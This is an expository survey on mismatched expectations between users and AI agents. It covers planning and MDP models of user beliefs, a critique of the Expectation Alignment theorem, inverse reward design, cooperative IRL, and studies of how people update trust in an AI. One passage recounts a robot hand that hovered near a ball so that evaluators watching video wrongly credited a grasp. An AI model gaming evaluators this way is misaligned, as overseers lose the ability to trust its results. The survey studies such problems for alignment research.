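# How users' expectations of AI behaviour shift during interaction, and how agents can align them

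## What it means for a user and an agent to have mismatched expectations

An AI agent is a program that takes a task from a person, such as booking travel, editing code or tidying files, and chooses and carries out actions to complete it. The person states the objective in a *specification*, which may be an instruction, a goal, feedback on earlier work, or a reward function (a rule that scores what the agent does). The person's *expectation* is their belief about what the agent will do or bring about in response. An *expectation mismatch* is a difference between the behaviour or outcome the person expects and the one the agent produces. Researchers in AI planning, human-computer interaction and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) all study such mismatches, often under different names.

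Suppose the shared drive in a small office is nearly full, and someone on the staff asks an agent to free up space. She expects it to move old project folders to the archive, where anyone can still open them, as a colleague did last year. The agent plans to delete the folders instead, and it shows her the plan before starting. She stops it and rewrites the request to say that it should archive the old folders and delete nothing. She had assumed the agent would treat other people's files as a careful colleague would, but now she thinks it will do whatever is quickest within her wording. The agent archives the folders, and she looks at the result. When she later asks it to clean up a mailing list, she uses what she has learned and says at the outset that nobody should be taken off the list.

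Her specification and her beliefs about the agent can change separately, even though one event changed both here. Suppose she reads the deletion plan and remembers that a nightly backup keeps a copy of everything. She might leave the request unchanged and expect deletion from now on. Or suppose the office manager tells her, before the agent has done anything, that an auditor needs the accounts folder left where it is. She adds a line to the request, but her beliefs about the agent stay the same.

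*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on agents and interaction design, distinguishes changes in a user's request from changes in the user's understanding of the agent. In one of its examples, a user tells a travel-booking agent that flying from JFK is fine if it saves at least $100, which improves the specification. The same user may then come to believe that the agent will remember the $100 rule on future trips. If the agent stores nothing between bookings, the user's understanding of it has become less accurate even though the request has improved.

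### Three models

To say exactly where a user and an agent differ, planning researchers write the user's picture of the agent in the same form as the agent's own representation of the task. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use a standard planning model. It contains the facts that can be true or false, the actions available, the starting situation, the goal, and a cost for each action. Each action has preconditions, a set of facts it makes true (its "adds") and a set it makes false (its "dels"). If *s* is the set of facts that hold now, and the preconditions of action *a* hold in *s*, then taking *a* leads to

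$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{dels}(a)) \cup \mathrm{adds}(a).$$

Deleting a folder from a drive makes "the folder is on the drive" false. Archiving it also makes that fact false, but makes "the folder is in the archive" true. A *plan* is a sequence of actions. It is valid if it ends in a state where the goal holds, and optimal if no valid plan has a lower total cost. Suppose the goal is "enough space is free", which either deleting or archiving the folder would achieve. If archiving takes a copy and then a removal, deleting takes only the removal, and every step has the same cost, then the optimal plan is to delete. The agent's calculation is correct, but the goal doesn't require the folder to be in the archive.

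Three models matter here. The *agent's model*, $\mathcal{M}^R$, is its representation of the task. The *user's model of the agent*, $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, is what the user believes about the agent's situation, abilities and way of choosing actions. The agent cannot read those beliefs, so it works from an estimate of them, $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h$. (The R stands for "robot", but the notation also covers software.) Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the user's model need not be executable. For example, the office worker may well expect an undo button that does not exist.

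The agent's estimate of the user's beliefs can be wrong even when its own model of the drive is accurate. It might wrongly assume she knows that deletion is its default, and so see no reason to show her the plan. The agent's own model can also be wrong, which is one reason *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) extends the scheme to six types of model. One of these describes the task as it really is, and neither party has access to it. If the archive is full but the agent believes it has space, aligning the user's beliefs with the agent's model gives her the same false belief.

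The planning model above assumes that every action has a single certain effect. Copying a folder across a network sometimes fails, and a *Markov decision process* (MDP) allows for that. An MDP has a set of states (on the drive, every possible arrangement of the files), a set of actions, a starting state, and transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, which give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s'*. It also has a *reward* $R(s,a)$, a number that scores taking an action in a state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. A plan is a fixed list, whereas a policy also covers the case where the copy fails: try again, say, and leave the original alone until the copy succeeds. Solving the MDP means finding a policy that makes the expected value of

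$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

as large as possible. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, split the reward off from everything else and call the rest the domain. That is a handy division for this subject. The user hands over the reward, so both sides have the same one. They can still disagree about the domain, and then the same reward leads to one policy in the user's head and another in the agent's.

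Users don't think of an agent as a list of transition probabilities. That formal model is a theorist's reconstruction of what psychologists call a mental model, which is hard to measure. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, lists methods such as interviews, free drawing, card sorting and prediction tests. Each method assumes something different about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare. The formal work mostly avoids this problem by stipulating what the user believes.

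### Where the mismatch comes from

Sreedharan (2023), in *Human-Aware AI*, traces expectation mismatch to differences in knowledge, in inferential capability and in vocabulary.

Differences in knowledge are the easiest to picture. Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in `.gitignore`, which tells the version-control program Git what to leave out. If the belief is false, the programmer may send sensitive data to an outside company without noticing. Telling the programmer beforehand that the agent can read those files would prevent this.

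More facts do not always help, though, because a user and an agent can agree on every fact about the drive and still expect different plans. The office worker may know that the agent can delete files and that deleting is quicker than archiving, yet not realise that the agent might therefore delete them. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people handle probabilities badly and may reason as if each action had one definite result, which makes it easy to overlook some possible outcomes. *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), a review of how AI systems represent people, adds that the user's predictions depend on the reasoning ability she ascribes to the agent. She might be an excellent planner herself and still predict the agent badly because she thinks it is too simple to find a shortcut.

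The user and the agent may also understand the word "old" differently. The agent may go by the date of the last edit, while she means projects the office has finished. The agent would then count a lease as old if nobody had edited it for three years, even if it still binds the office. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) uses the term "vocabulary reconciliation" for repairs of this kind, which include adding a missing concept to the system, teaching a new one to the person, and correcting a word that the two sides attach to different things. The paper also describes a harder case, in which a system outperforms people and human vocabulary has no adequate terms for explaining what the system does.

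A single surprise rarely shows what caused it. An office worker who objects to the deletion plan may not have known deletion was possible, may have known but not thought it through, or may have meant something else by "old". If the agent guesses the wrong cause, its explanation won't address the actual misunderstanding.

### Where the idea comes from

One root of the subject is the study of human conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that a speaker's contribution to a conversation is complete only when the partner has given evidence of understanding it. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies, "have a car?" He has not yet succeeded in asking his question, even though he has said it aloud. To succeed, the two must reach a shared belief that she has understood him "to a criterion sufficient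 for current purposes", a process Clark and Brennan call *grounding*.

By that standard, an agent that replies "Sure, freeing up space now" has given very weak evidence that it understood the request. The deletion plan was much better evidence because it showed how the agent had interpreted the request. Clark and Brennan also help explain why the request was so short. People try to minimise the *joint* effort of speaker and listener, and it often takes less effort to say something inadequate and let the other party help fix it than to compose a complete statement. That is a sensible habit with an agent too, provided the request is clarified before the agent deletes any files.

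Interface research reached a similar idea by studying machines. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gulfs between a user and a system. The *gulf of execution* lies between what the user wants and what she has to tell the system to get it. The *gulf of evaluation* lies between what the system displays and what she needs to know to judge the result. In the paper's example, a user wants to control how fast the water level in a tank rises, but the meter shows only the level, so she has to watch it over time and work out the rate herself. A user whose agent reports only how much space it freed is in much the same position.

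Designers can narrow these gulfs by moving the system towards the user, and users can narrow them by learning to think in the system's terms. Hutchins and colleagues were wary of the second approach, because a user who adopts the system's way of seeing a task may stop forming intentions that the system offers no way to express. They also warned that practice can make an awkward interface feel direct even though the gulf is as wide as before. So a user who is no longer surprised by an agent may understand it well, or may have stopped asking for certain things. Their analysis does not cover machines that choose how to carry out a request. A text editor of 1985 carried out the command it received, and the user did not have to predict which of several ways it would pick.

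Planning researchers studied that problem as human-aware AI. In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Kambhampati argued that building agents that get along with people poses basic research problems, which adding a user interface afterwards will not solve. Early work treated the human as an observer trying to make sense of a robot, which had to behave understandably or explain itself. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) showed that the gap between the two models, which can explain why a plan puzzles someone, can also help an agent work out what a person meant by a request based on false beliefs.

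The most recent strand is *bidirectional alignment*. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers, mostly from January 2019 to January 2024, and criticises much alignment research for treating the problem as static and one-way. It pairs "aligning AI to humans", which means using human specifications to train, steer and customise AI, with "aligning humans to AI", which means helping people understand, critique, collaborate with and adapt to it. A 2025 workshop on the idea drew over 100 submissions, according to *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025).

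Their framework covers much more than the shared drive, including whole societies and people who never use an AI system but are affected by it. It is better for organising a literature than for judging whether a particular user is right about a particular agent, where the planning models are more useful. The phrase "aligning humans to AI" also needs some care because, as Long and Chilton stress, a user who adapts to an agent has not necessarily improved anything. Checking an agent's work less and delegating more to it is progress only if the agent deserves that trust.

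### How this differs from learning a preference

*Goal Alignment* argues that a user's beliefs about an agent skew everything the user tells it. This is an objection to a common approach to alignment, which assumes that what a person wants is fixed and hidden. In that approach, the agent infers what the person wants from their instructions, choices or demonstrations, and treats their slips as noise. A false belief about the agent is a more serious problem than noise because it skews the evidence in the same direction every time, so collecting more evidence does not average the error away.

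Mechergui and Sreedharan illustrate mismatched expectations with a household robot. A user asks for tea and adds a plan to fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the cupboard and make the tea, not knowing that the robot cannot climb ladders. If the robot treats the plan as a literal record of preferences, it has nothing it can carry out. If it works out what the plan would achieve in the user's model, it can see that good leaves may be part of the goal. Using the ladder may also be part of the goal, so the robot still has to find out which one the user cares about. Asking whether the original request was complete will not settle this, because what people leave out depends partly on what they believe, as when they don't think to specify that tea should contain water.

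*Expectation Alignment* makes the stronger claim that sometimes no "true" reward function exists for the agent to learn. For example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the supervisor is mistaken about which is which. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor makes the agent press the unsafe switch, so no reward can both look right to the supervisor and produce the safe outcome.

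The example depends on rewards being defined for actions taken in a state. The agent can take no action in an end state, so the supervisor can reward only the pressing of switches. If the supervisor could reward *arriving* in the safe state, one reward function would work in both models. The impossibility is therefore narrower than it first sounds, but it fits ordinary requests fairly well, because people often specify a means ("press that one", "clear out the old folders") without stating the goal.

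Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the agent should aim at the outcome the user expected, which carries over from one model to the other even where the reward does not. This still gives the agent a fixed target, but what the user wants can also change because of something the agent shows her. The office worker might see from the deletion plan how much of the drive is junk and decide that she wants most of it gone after all.

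## How a specification can suit the user's beliefs and still fail

The Expectation Alignment framework of Mechergui and Sreedharan considers a single request at one moment, leaving out changes of mind. It compares what the request would lead to under the user's model of the agent with what it would lead to under the agent's own model. The specification is a reward function, but much of the reasoning also applies to instructions.

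### From an expectation to a reward

Without its reward, an MDP is a *domain*. The user has one domain in mind and the agent plans with another:

$$\mathcal{D}^H=\langle S, A^H, T^H, \gamma^H, s_0\rangle, \qquad \mathcal{D}^R=\langle S, A^R, T^R, \gamma^R, s_0\rangle.$$

Both have the same states $S$ and starting state $s_0$, but the actions, transition probabilities and discount factors may differ. If the office worker with the full drive thinks her agent cannot delete files, deletion belongs to $A^R$ but not to $A^H$.

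To describe what the user expects, Mechergui and Sreedharan use *occupancy frequency*, which measures how often a policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions counting for less:

$$x^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a \mid \pi).$$

Adding up $x^\pi(s,a)$ over all actions gives $x^\pi(s)$, the frequency of the state. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to 1. The paper's linear programs leave that factor out, which doesn't change whether a frequency is zero. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a robot starts in the hall, moves to the kitchen at its first step and stays there. The hall has frequency 0.1, the kitchen 0.9 and every other room 0.

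The *expectation set* $\mathbb{E}^H$ is a list of conditions on these frequencies. Each element has the form $e=\langle S_e,\mathcal{O},k\rangle$, where $S_e$ is a set of states, $\mathcal{O}$ is one of $<,>,\leq,\geq,=$, and $k$ is a number from 0 to 1. A policy satisfies the element in domain $\mathcal{D}$, written $e\models_{\mathcal{D}}\pi$, if

$$\sum_{s\in S_e}x^\pi(s)\;\;\mathcal{O}\;\;k$$

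is true when the frequencies come from $\mathcal{D}$. The office worker has two such conditions. States with enough free space should have a frequency above 0, and states in which somebody's folder is gone for good should have a frequency of exactly 0.

Thresholds other than zero are harder to interpret, because discounting makes a state's frequency depend on both when the agent reaches it and how likely the agent is to reach it. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a state has a frequency of about 0.35 if the agent is certain to reach it after ten steps and then never leaves. The frequency is about the same if the agent has only a 0.39 probability of reaching the state after one step and then staying there. But "above 0" is a weak requirement, since a policy that succeeds one time in a thousand meets it.

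Mechergui and Sreedharan don't assume that people carry such lists in their heads. They also explain why a user would not simply provide the list. It could be far longer than a reward function, and it would have to include outcomes that she never considers because she thinks they are impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

The user also has some idea of how the agent chooses a policy. Her *planning function* $\mathcal{P}^H$ takes a domain and a reward and returns the set of policies she thinks the agent might pick. An office worker who knows the agent can delete files, but assumes it will archive them instead, may have the right domain but the wrong planning function.

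A reward $\mathcal{R}$ is *human-sufficient* if every policy she thinks the agent might pick would meet all her expectations in her own domain:

$$e\models_{\mathcal{D}^H}\pi \quad\text{for every } \pi\in\mathcal{P}^H(\langle\mathcal{D}^H,\mathcal{R}\rangle) \text{ and every } e\in\mathbb{E}^H.$$

A human-sufficient reward is easy to write. A construction in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the wanted actions in each state a reward of 0 and all others −1, which makes exactly the wanted policies optimal. So if the user expects the agent to optimise and can think of any policy that would work in her domain, she can write a human-sufficient reward by scoring the agent on whether it follows that policy at each step. But such a reward is fragile because it doesn't represent the goal those steps were meant to achieve.

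A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if optimising it in the agent's own domain could produce a policy that breaks an expectation. In symbols, some policy $\pi$ is optimal for $\langle\mathcal{D}^R,\mathcal{R}\rangle$ and some $e\in\mathbb{E}^H$ has $e\not\models_{\mathcal{D}^R}\pi$. One such policy is enough, since the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Suppose the office worker gives a reward of 1 for free space, minus a small penalty per step, and believes that archiving is the only way to get it. Her reward is human-sufficient, but it is misspecified because the agent can also delete, which takes fewer steps.

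Finally, a policy $\pi^E$ is *expectation-aligned* if $e\models_{\mathcal{D}^R}\pi^E$ for every $e\in\mathbb{E}^H$, meaning that it does what the user expected in the domain where the agent really operates. The agent must find such a policy or recognise that none exists. This condition does not depend on the user's reward, so a policy that takes a hundred times as long as necessary is as well aligned as a quick one, unless she also has expectations about time.

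### The two switches

The office worker could easily repair her mistake by also penalising every state in which a folder is gone. The new reward would then work in both domains. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the two switches to argue that some mistakes have no such repair.

The supervisor believes the left switch is the safe one, but in the agent's domain the right switch is. The expectation set requires the safe state to have a frequency above 0 and the unsafe state to have a frequency of 0. The supervisor can reward only switch presses, so a reward function consists of two numbers, $R(s_0,\text{left})$ and $R(s_0,\text{right})$.

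The agent is sure to end up safe only if right is the only optimal choice, which requires $R(s_0,\text{right})>R(s_0,\text{left})$. But the supervisor would reject that reward, because she would expect the agent to press right and land in the unsafe state. She might accept equal rewards if she believed the agent would break the tie by pressing left, but left would then also be optimal in the agent's domain, where it leads to the unsafe state.

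Theorem 1 states that the two domains can differ so that, for some expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. This holds even if the user expects the agent to choose from only some of the optimal policies. The theorem is the basis for the claim that there may be no true reward to learn.

### Does the proof work?

The example does not work if the safe state is an end state that allows no actions. The supervisor expects the agent to *visit* the safe state, but the framework measures visits by adding up the actions taken there, so the state's frequency would be 0 even when the agent reaches it. No policy would then meet her expectation in either domain, and she would have no human-sufficient reward to begin with.

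The usual remedy is to give each end state a dummy action, "stay", which leaves the agent where it is. The safe state then has a frequency of $\gamma$ if the agent presses the correct switch. But a reward can now attach to that action. Suppose $R(\text{safe},\text{stay})=1$ and every other reward is 0. In the supervisor's domain, pressing left has value $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and pressing right has value 0, so she expects the agent to press left and end up safe. In the agent's domain the values are swapped, so it presses right and ends up safe, which means the same reward function is right in both domains. The two switches therefore support the theorem only if arriving in an end state counts as a visit but can never earn a reward. In their own experiments, Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to states, and the example would fail with rewards of that kind.

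The theorem as worded is still true, but trivially so. If the agent's domain is chosen so that the wanted state is out of reach, no policy can succeed, so every reward is misspecified. The more interesting claim, that there may be no shared reward even when the agent *could* do what the user wants, needs a different example.

For example, a delivery robot might start in a lift and have to visit both the post room and the lab. The user believes the lift opens into the post room, but it opens into the lab. Each room leads to a hall, where the robot can turn towards either room. The user's domain and the agent's domain differ only in where the lift opens. When the robot reaches the hall, it should turn towards the lab in the user's domain, because it has already visited the post room, but towards the post room in the agent's domain, because it has already visited the lab.

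No reward on states, actions or arrivals can produce both turns. The two domains are identical from the hall onwards, so the same turn is best in both. A policy picks one action per state, so the robot turns the same way every time it returns to the hall. Any reward that sends it to the lab in the user's domain also sends it back to the lab repeatedly in the real building, and it never reaches the post room. Making the two turns equally good also fails, because the wrong turn would then be optimal too.

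The problem in this version can be avoided, but only by changing the states. If the state recorded which rooms the robot had already visited, a reward for having visited both would work in either domain. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention such expanded states as a way to handle expectations about sequence. The form of the theorem that holds is therefore limited to rewards without memory on a fixed set of states. It doesn't rule out stating an objective that is right in both domains, such as "visit both rooms".

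Whether a reward still works in a new environment depends on whether it is attached to states or to actions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already proved nearly the reverse of the two-switch result. In its example, the user wants the agent to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In a second environment, the effects are swapped. An agent that does as she wants settles in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second, so no reward on states alone can be right in both, but a reward on the actions would be. The supervisor at the switches has the opposite problem, because she cares where the agent ends up but can only reward its actions.

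Work on learning rewards from demonstrations supports the same conclusion. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines a learned reward as "disentangled" if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward when the transition probabilities change. *f-IRL* (2020) includes a theorem that a reward with this property under every possible set of transition probabilities must depend only on the state. The delivery robot shows that depending only on the state is not always enough, because its user wants a particular history rather than a particular place.

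### Methods that look for one true reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan direct their theorem at inverse reward design, which they say it rules out. In that method, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design*, the agent treats the reward it receives as evidence about a true reward that the designer failed to write down exactly. It assumes that the designer had a particular world $\widetilde{M}$ in mind and chose a reward that would work well there. If $w^*$ stands for the weights of the true reward and $\widetilde{w}$ for the weights she wrote, then

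$$P(\widetilde{w}\mid w^*,\widetilde{M})\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\widetilde{w},\widetilde{M})\,]\big).$$

Here $\xi$ is a course of behaviour, $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible true reward given the written one. In the paper's example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target and keep off the grass, and the world she has in mind contains no lava. A true reward that penalises lava fits what she wrote just as well as one that ignores it. So when the robot meets lava, it is uncertain whether the true reward penalises lava, and a cautious planner goes round.

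"Rules out" is too strong for the two-switch example. Suppose the supervisor has rewarded pressing left, which takes the agent to the safe state in her mistaken domain $\widetilde{M}$. In this method the true rewards attach to states, so the best explanation of her reward is that she values the safe state. An agent that plans in the real domain with a reward for the safe state presses right. The criticism does hold for the delivery robot, where no true reward on the original states would produce the wanted route in both buildings. The method also needs somebody to supply $\widetilde{M}$. In the lava experiments, the designer's world lacks a kind of terrain, which is a gap in her experience. A false belief about which switch does what is harder for an agent to know about.

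Assistance games do not use a written reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function, $R(s,a^{\mathbf{H}},a^{\mathbf{R}};\theta)$. Only the human sees $\theta$, the parameter that determines what is rewarded. Because both players receive the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. But the game has a single transition function for both players, and $\theta$ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't, so the model does not include a human with false beliefs about the robot.

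One of the paper's examples shows the loss such a belief could cause. A human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth slightly more to her than one of each (1.02 against 1), but a human who knows the robot's options makes one of each anyway, to show that she is nearly indifferent. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

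If she wrongly believes that the robot can only make 90 of one item or the other, signalling indifference seems pointless to her, so she makes two staples. The robot assumes that she knows its options, concludes that she clearly prefers staples, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. Neither player has made an error of reasoning, but the robot has mistaken her false belief for a preference.

### Modelling false beliefs separately from wishes

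Defenders of the search for a true reward have a good reply. If a false belief about how the world works distorts what a person does or says, the agent can estimate the belief separately and then correct for it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method of this kind. They assume that a person acts nearly optimally in the world as she imagines it, with transition probabilities $T$ that may differ from the real ones:

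$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

$Q(s,a)$ is how good an action looks to the user, and $V(s')$ is how good the next state looks to her. Standard methods insert the real $T$ and solve for the reward $R$. Reddy and colleagues first watch the user on tasks where they know $R$, and solve for the $T$ she believes in. They then use that estimate to infer what she wants on a new task. In simulated grid worlds with misinformed users, the two-stage method recovered the reward accurately, while the standard method failed to learn it.

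They also tested the idea on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players acted as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the method estimated that they expected a slower game than the real one. For each key press, the assistant predicted where the player expected the spacecraft to go and took the action that would bring it closest to there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

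At the two switches, this assistant would correctly press right, because the supervisor presses left expecting to end up safe. It would do so without settling on any reward, because in the game Reddy and colleagues treat what the player wants as the state she is trying to reach next. This is close to what Mechergui and Sreedharan recommend, and they cite Reddy and colleagues' work as a way to learn $\mathcal{D}^H$. The two groups disagree less about the two switches than the phrase "no true reward" suggests.

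This reply depends, however, on having a set of tasks with known rewards. Without them, a supervisor's choice of the left switch doesn't reveal whether she wants the safe state and has confused the switches, or wants the unsafe state and has them right. Reddy and colleagues report that dropping the known rewards usually makes the person's beliefs too hard to learn, and in their simulations a rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did much worse than theirs. Even one known task is too few, because everything the person does can then be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal. They also acknowledge that a player might know the physics but plan with a simplified version because the real physics takes too much computation. In the terms of Expectation Alignment, their method cannot always distinguish a wrong $\mathcal{D}^H$ from a limited $\mathcal{P}^H$.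 This may not matter for helping someone land a spacecraft, but it would matter if the agent had to decide whether to correct the person.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make a similar move for feedback. They start from a known case in which a robot hand hovered in front of a ball and the evaluators, watching on video, thought it had grasped the ball and gave it good marks. If the trainer knows what the evaluators believed, the trainer can credit the marks to grasping. Formally, an evaluator's mark for an observation $o$ is

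$$G_{\mathcal{O}}(o)=\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}[\epsilon(o)](\omega)\,R_\Omega(\omega),$$

where $[\epsilon(o)](\omega)$ is how far she believes feature $\omega$ to be present and $R_\Omega(\omega)$ is how much she likes it. The aim is to recover the likings from the marks. That can fail even when the trainer knows her beliefs exactly. If every video makes her believe both "the hand is near the ball" and "the hand has the ball", her marks reveal only the sum of the two values, and the trainer can't tell how she would judge a hand that was merely near. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all observations are varied enough to span the combinations of features that can really occur. Their paper is theoretical, and how often real evaluators meet that condition is an open question.

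An agent can also identify a user's false belief but fail to use it. *BASIS* (2026), an evaluation of AI systems on instructions that rest on mistaken beliefs, describes agents that can state the user's belief when asked directly but still carry out the instruction as though it were complete. The models in its experiments did better when a single prompt told them to infer the user's mental state and apply it than when they inferred it and proposed a solution in separate calls.

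### What the framework takes for granted

The assumption that the user and the agent share a state space is stronger than it looks. Mechergui and Sreedharan relax it a little: their framework still works if each of the agent's states corresponds to one of the user's and each of hers has at least one counterpart among the agent's, as when she has a simplified picture of the same task. It does not work when she draws a distinction that the agent lacks. If she uses "old" folders to mean finished projects, but the agent's states record only dates, two situations that differ for her are the same for the agent, so nothing in its domain corresponds to her expectation.

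The framework also assumes that the user's domain and planning function are known. Working these out is a large part of the problem, as the trouble with assuming known rewards showed, but newer work often makes a similar assumption. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives language models descriptions of both the agent's model and the human's, which an agent in an office would not have, and tests whether they can spot the discrepancy and ask a useful question about it.

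Mechergui and Sreedharan turn the framework into an algorithm that asks the user about particular states. They further assume that she reasons optimally, meaning that she foresees every policy that is optimal for her reward and correctly checks that each one meets her expectations. The agent can then conclude with certainty, for example, that she doesn't object to any state that an optimal policy visits in her domain. Real users overlook things, and an appendix loosens the assumption by letting her think that the agent picks policy $\pi$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta V^\pi(s_0)}$, so she considers better policies more likely but not certain. With this looser assumption, the agent can rule out fewer possibilities. The framework also doesn't cover mistakes in writing down the reward. If a minus sign is missing from the code, the agent gets a reward that was never human-sufficient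 and can't usefully infer her expectations from it.

The definitions also keep $\mathcal{D}^H$, $\mathcal{P}^H$ and $\mathbb{E}^H$ fixed over time. When the office worker reads the deletion plan, she adds deletion to the actions she thinks the agent can take, and the reward she wrote a minute earlier is no longer human-sufficient. One can apply the definitions again with the new domain, but they contain no rule for getting from the old domain to the new one. Models of repeated interaction try to supply that rule. The definitions also don't specify what the agent should do if the plan changes what she wants. If she decides that the old folders can be deleted after all, $\mathbb{E}^H$ no longer includes her condition about lost folders, and the plan that was wrong when the agent proposed it becomes expectation-aligned.

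## How people revise their beliefs about an agent from experience

The simplest way to learn about an agent is to count how often it succeeds. Suppose the office worker believes that her agent will do a filing job correctly with probability $p$. She holds that belief with a certain strength $S$, which one can picture as the number of past jobs the belief is worth. After she has watched some more jobs, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, moves her belief to

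$$\frac{S\,p+\text{successes}}{S+\text{trials}}.$$

Statisticians call this a *Beta–Bernoulli update*. It assumes that the agent has a single fixed success rate, which the user is trying to estimate. If her estimate $p$ is 0.7 and its weight $S$ is 10 observations, her belief is equivalent to having seen seven successes and three failures. One more failure would lower her estimate to 7/11, or 0.636, whereas one more success would raise it to 8/11, or 0.727. The failure changes her estimate more than twice as much because she expected a success, which makes a failure more informative, and not because she is prejudiced against machines.

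If $S$ were 2, the same failure would lower her belief to 0.467, and if $S$ were 100, only to 0.693. Even if she updates correctly, her belief can stay far from the truth for a while. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time and she sees three successes in ten jobs, her belief falls from 0.7 only to 0.5 when $S$ is 10.

### Learning at half speed

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tests how closely people follow this rule. In the study, 240 American adults used an AI assistant for three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task (7,200 trials in all). The assistant's scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the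 AI answer, and then saw the AI's answer next to the correct one. They then used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time.

The experimenters also needed a value of $S$ for each person, so before each task they asked what the participant would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were incorrect. Under the Beta–Bernoulli rule those two beliefs differ by $1/(S+1)$, so someone who answers 0.727 and 0.636 has an $S$ of 10. The benchmark therefore compares how people react with how they predicted they would react.

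Participants changed their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule called for (a slope of 0.52). The strictest analysis could use only 3,430 updates because many of the hypothetical answers made no sense. For instance, a participant might expect to think better of the AI after a mistake. Looser analyses, some of which assigned a value of $S$ where the answers gave none, produced slopes between 0.47 and 0.49. If the office worker in the earlier example updated half as much as Bayes' rule called for, her estimate after ten jobs would be 0.6 instead of 0.5, while the true figure is 0.3.

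A slope of one half could mean that people learn too little from feedback, or that they had overestimated how much a single answer would sway them. The fixed values of $S$ don't settle which explanation is right, because the analysis used them for only some of the participants.

These beliefs affect what people do, which is why some planning methods keep track of a user's trust. When belief and self-confidence were analysed together, a belief 10 points higher raised the odds that a participant would hand the question to the AI by about 21%, while self-confidence 10 points higher lowered them by about 14%. Participants with more general trust in automation also tended to start with higher beliefs, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale.

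Participants in the experiment saw how the AI had done even when they had answered the question themselves. In an office, someone who stops giving the agent a certain task also stops finding out whether it would have done that task well. If their opinion of the agent is too low, it can then stay that way indefinitely, however good they are at revising their beliefs from evidence.

### Reports that did not move

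*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that participants' reported beliefs did not change at all after 67.3% of the trials. When the unchanged reports were left out, the slope rose from 0.494 to 0.949. The average slope of one half therefore does not mean that everybody moves the slider a little less than they should.

The second figure covers only the rounds in which participants moved the slider, so Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding from it that people who respond to feedback at all respond almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose Bayes' rule calls for a fall of 6 points after each of two failures, and a participant's real belief falls by 3 each time. She doesn't move the slider for a 3-point change, but after the second failure she moves it by 6. An analyst who looks only at the rounds in which the slider moved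 will find a 6-point move where Bayes' rule called for 6 points, which gives a slope of 1, although her belief is changing half as much as Bayes' rule requires.

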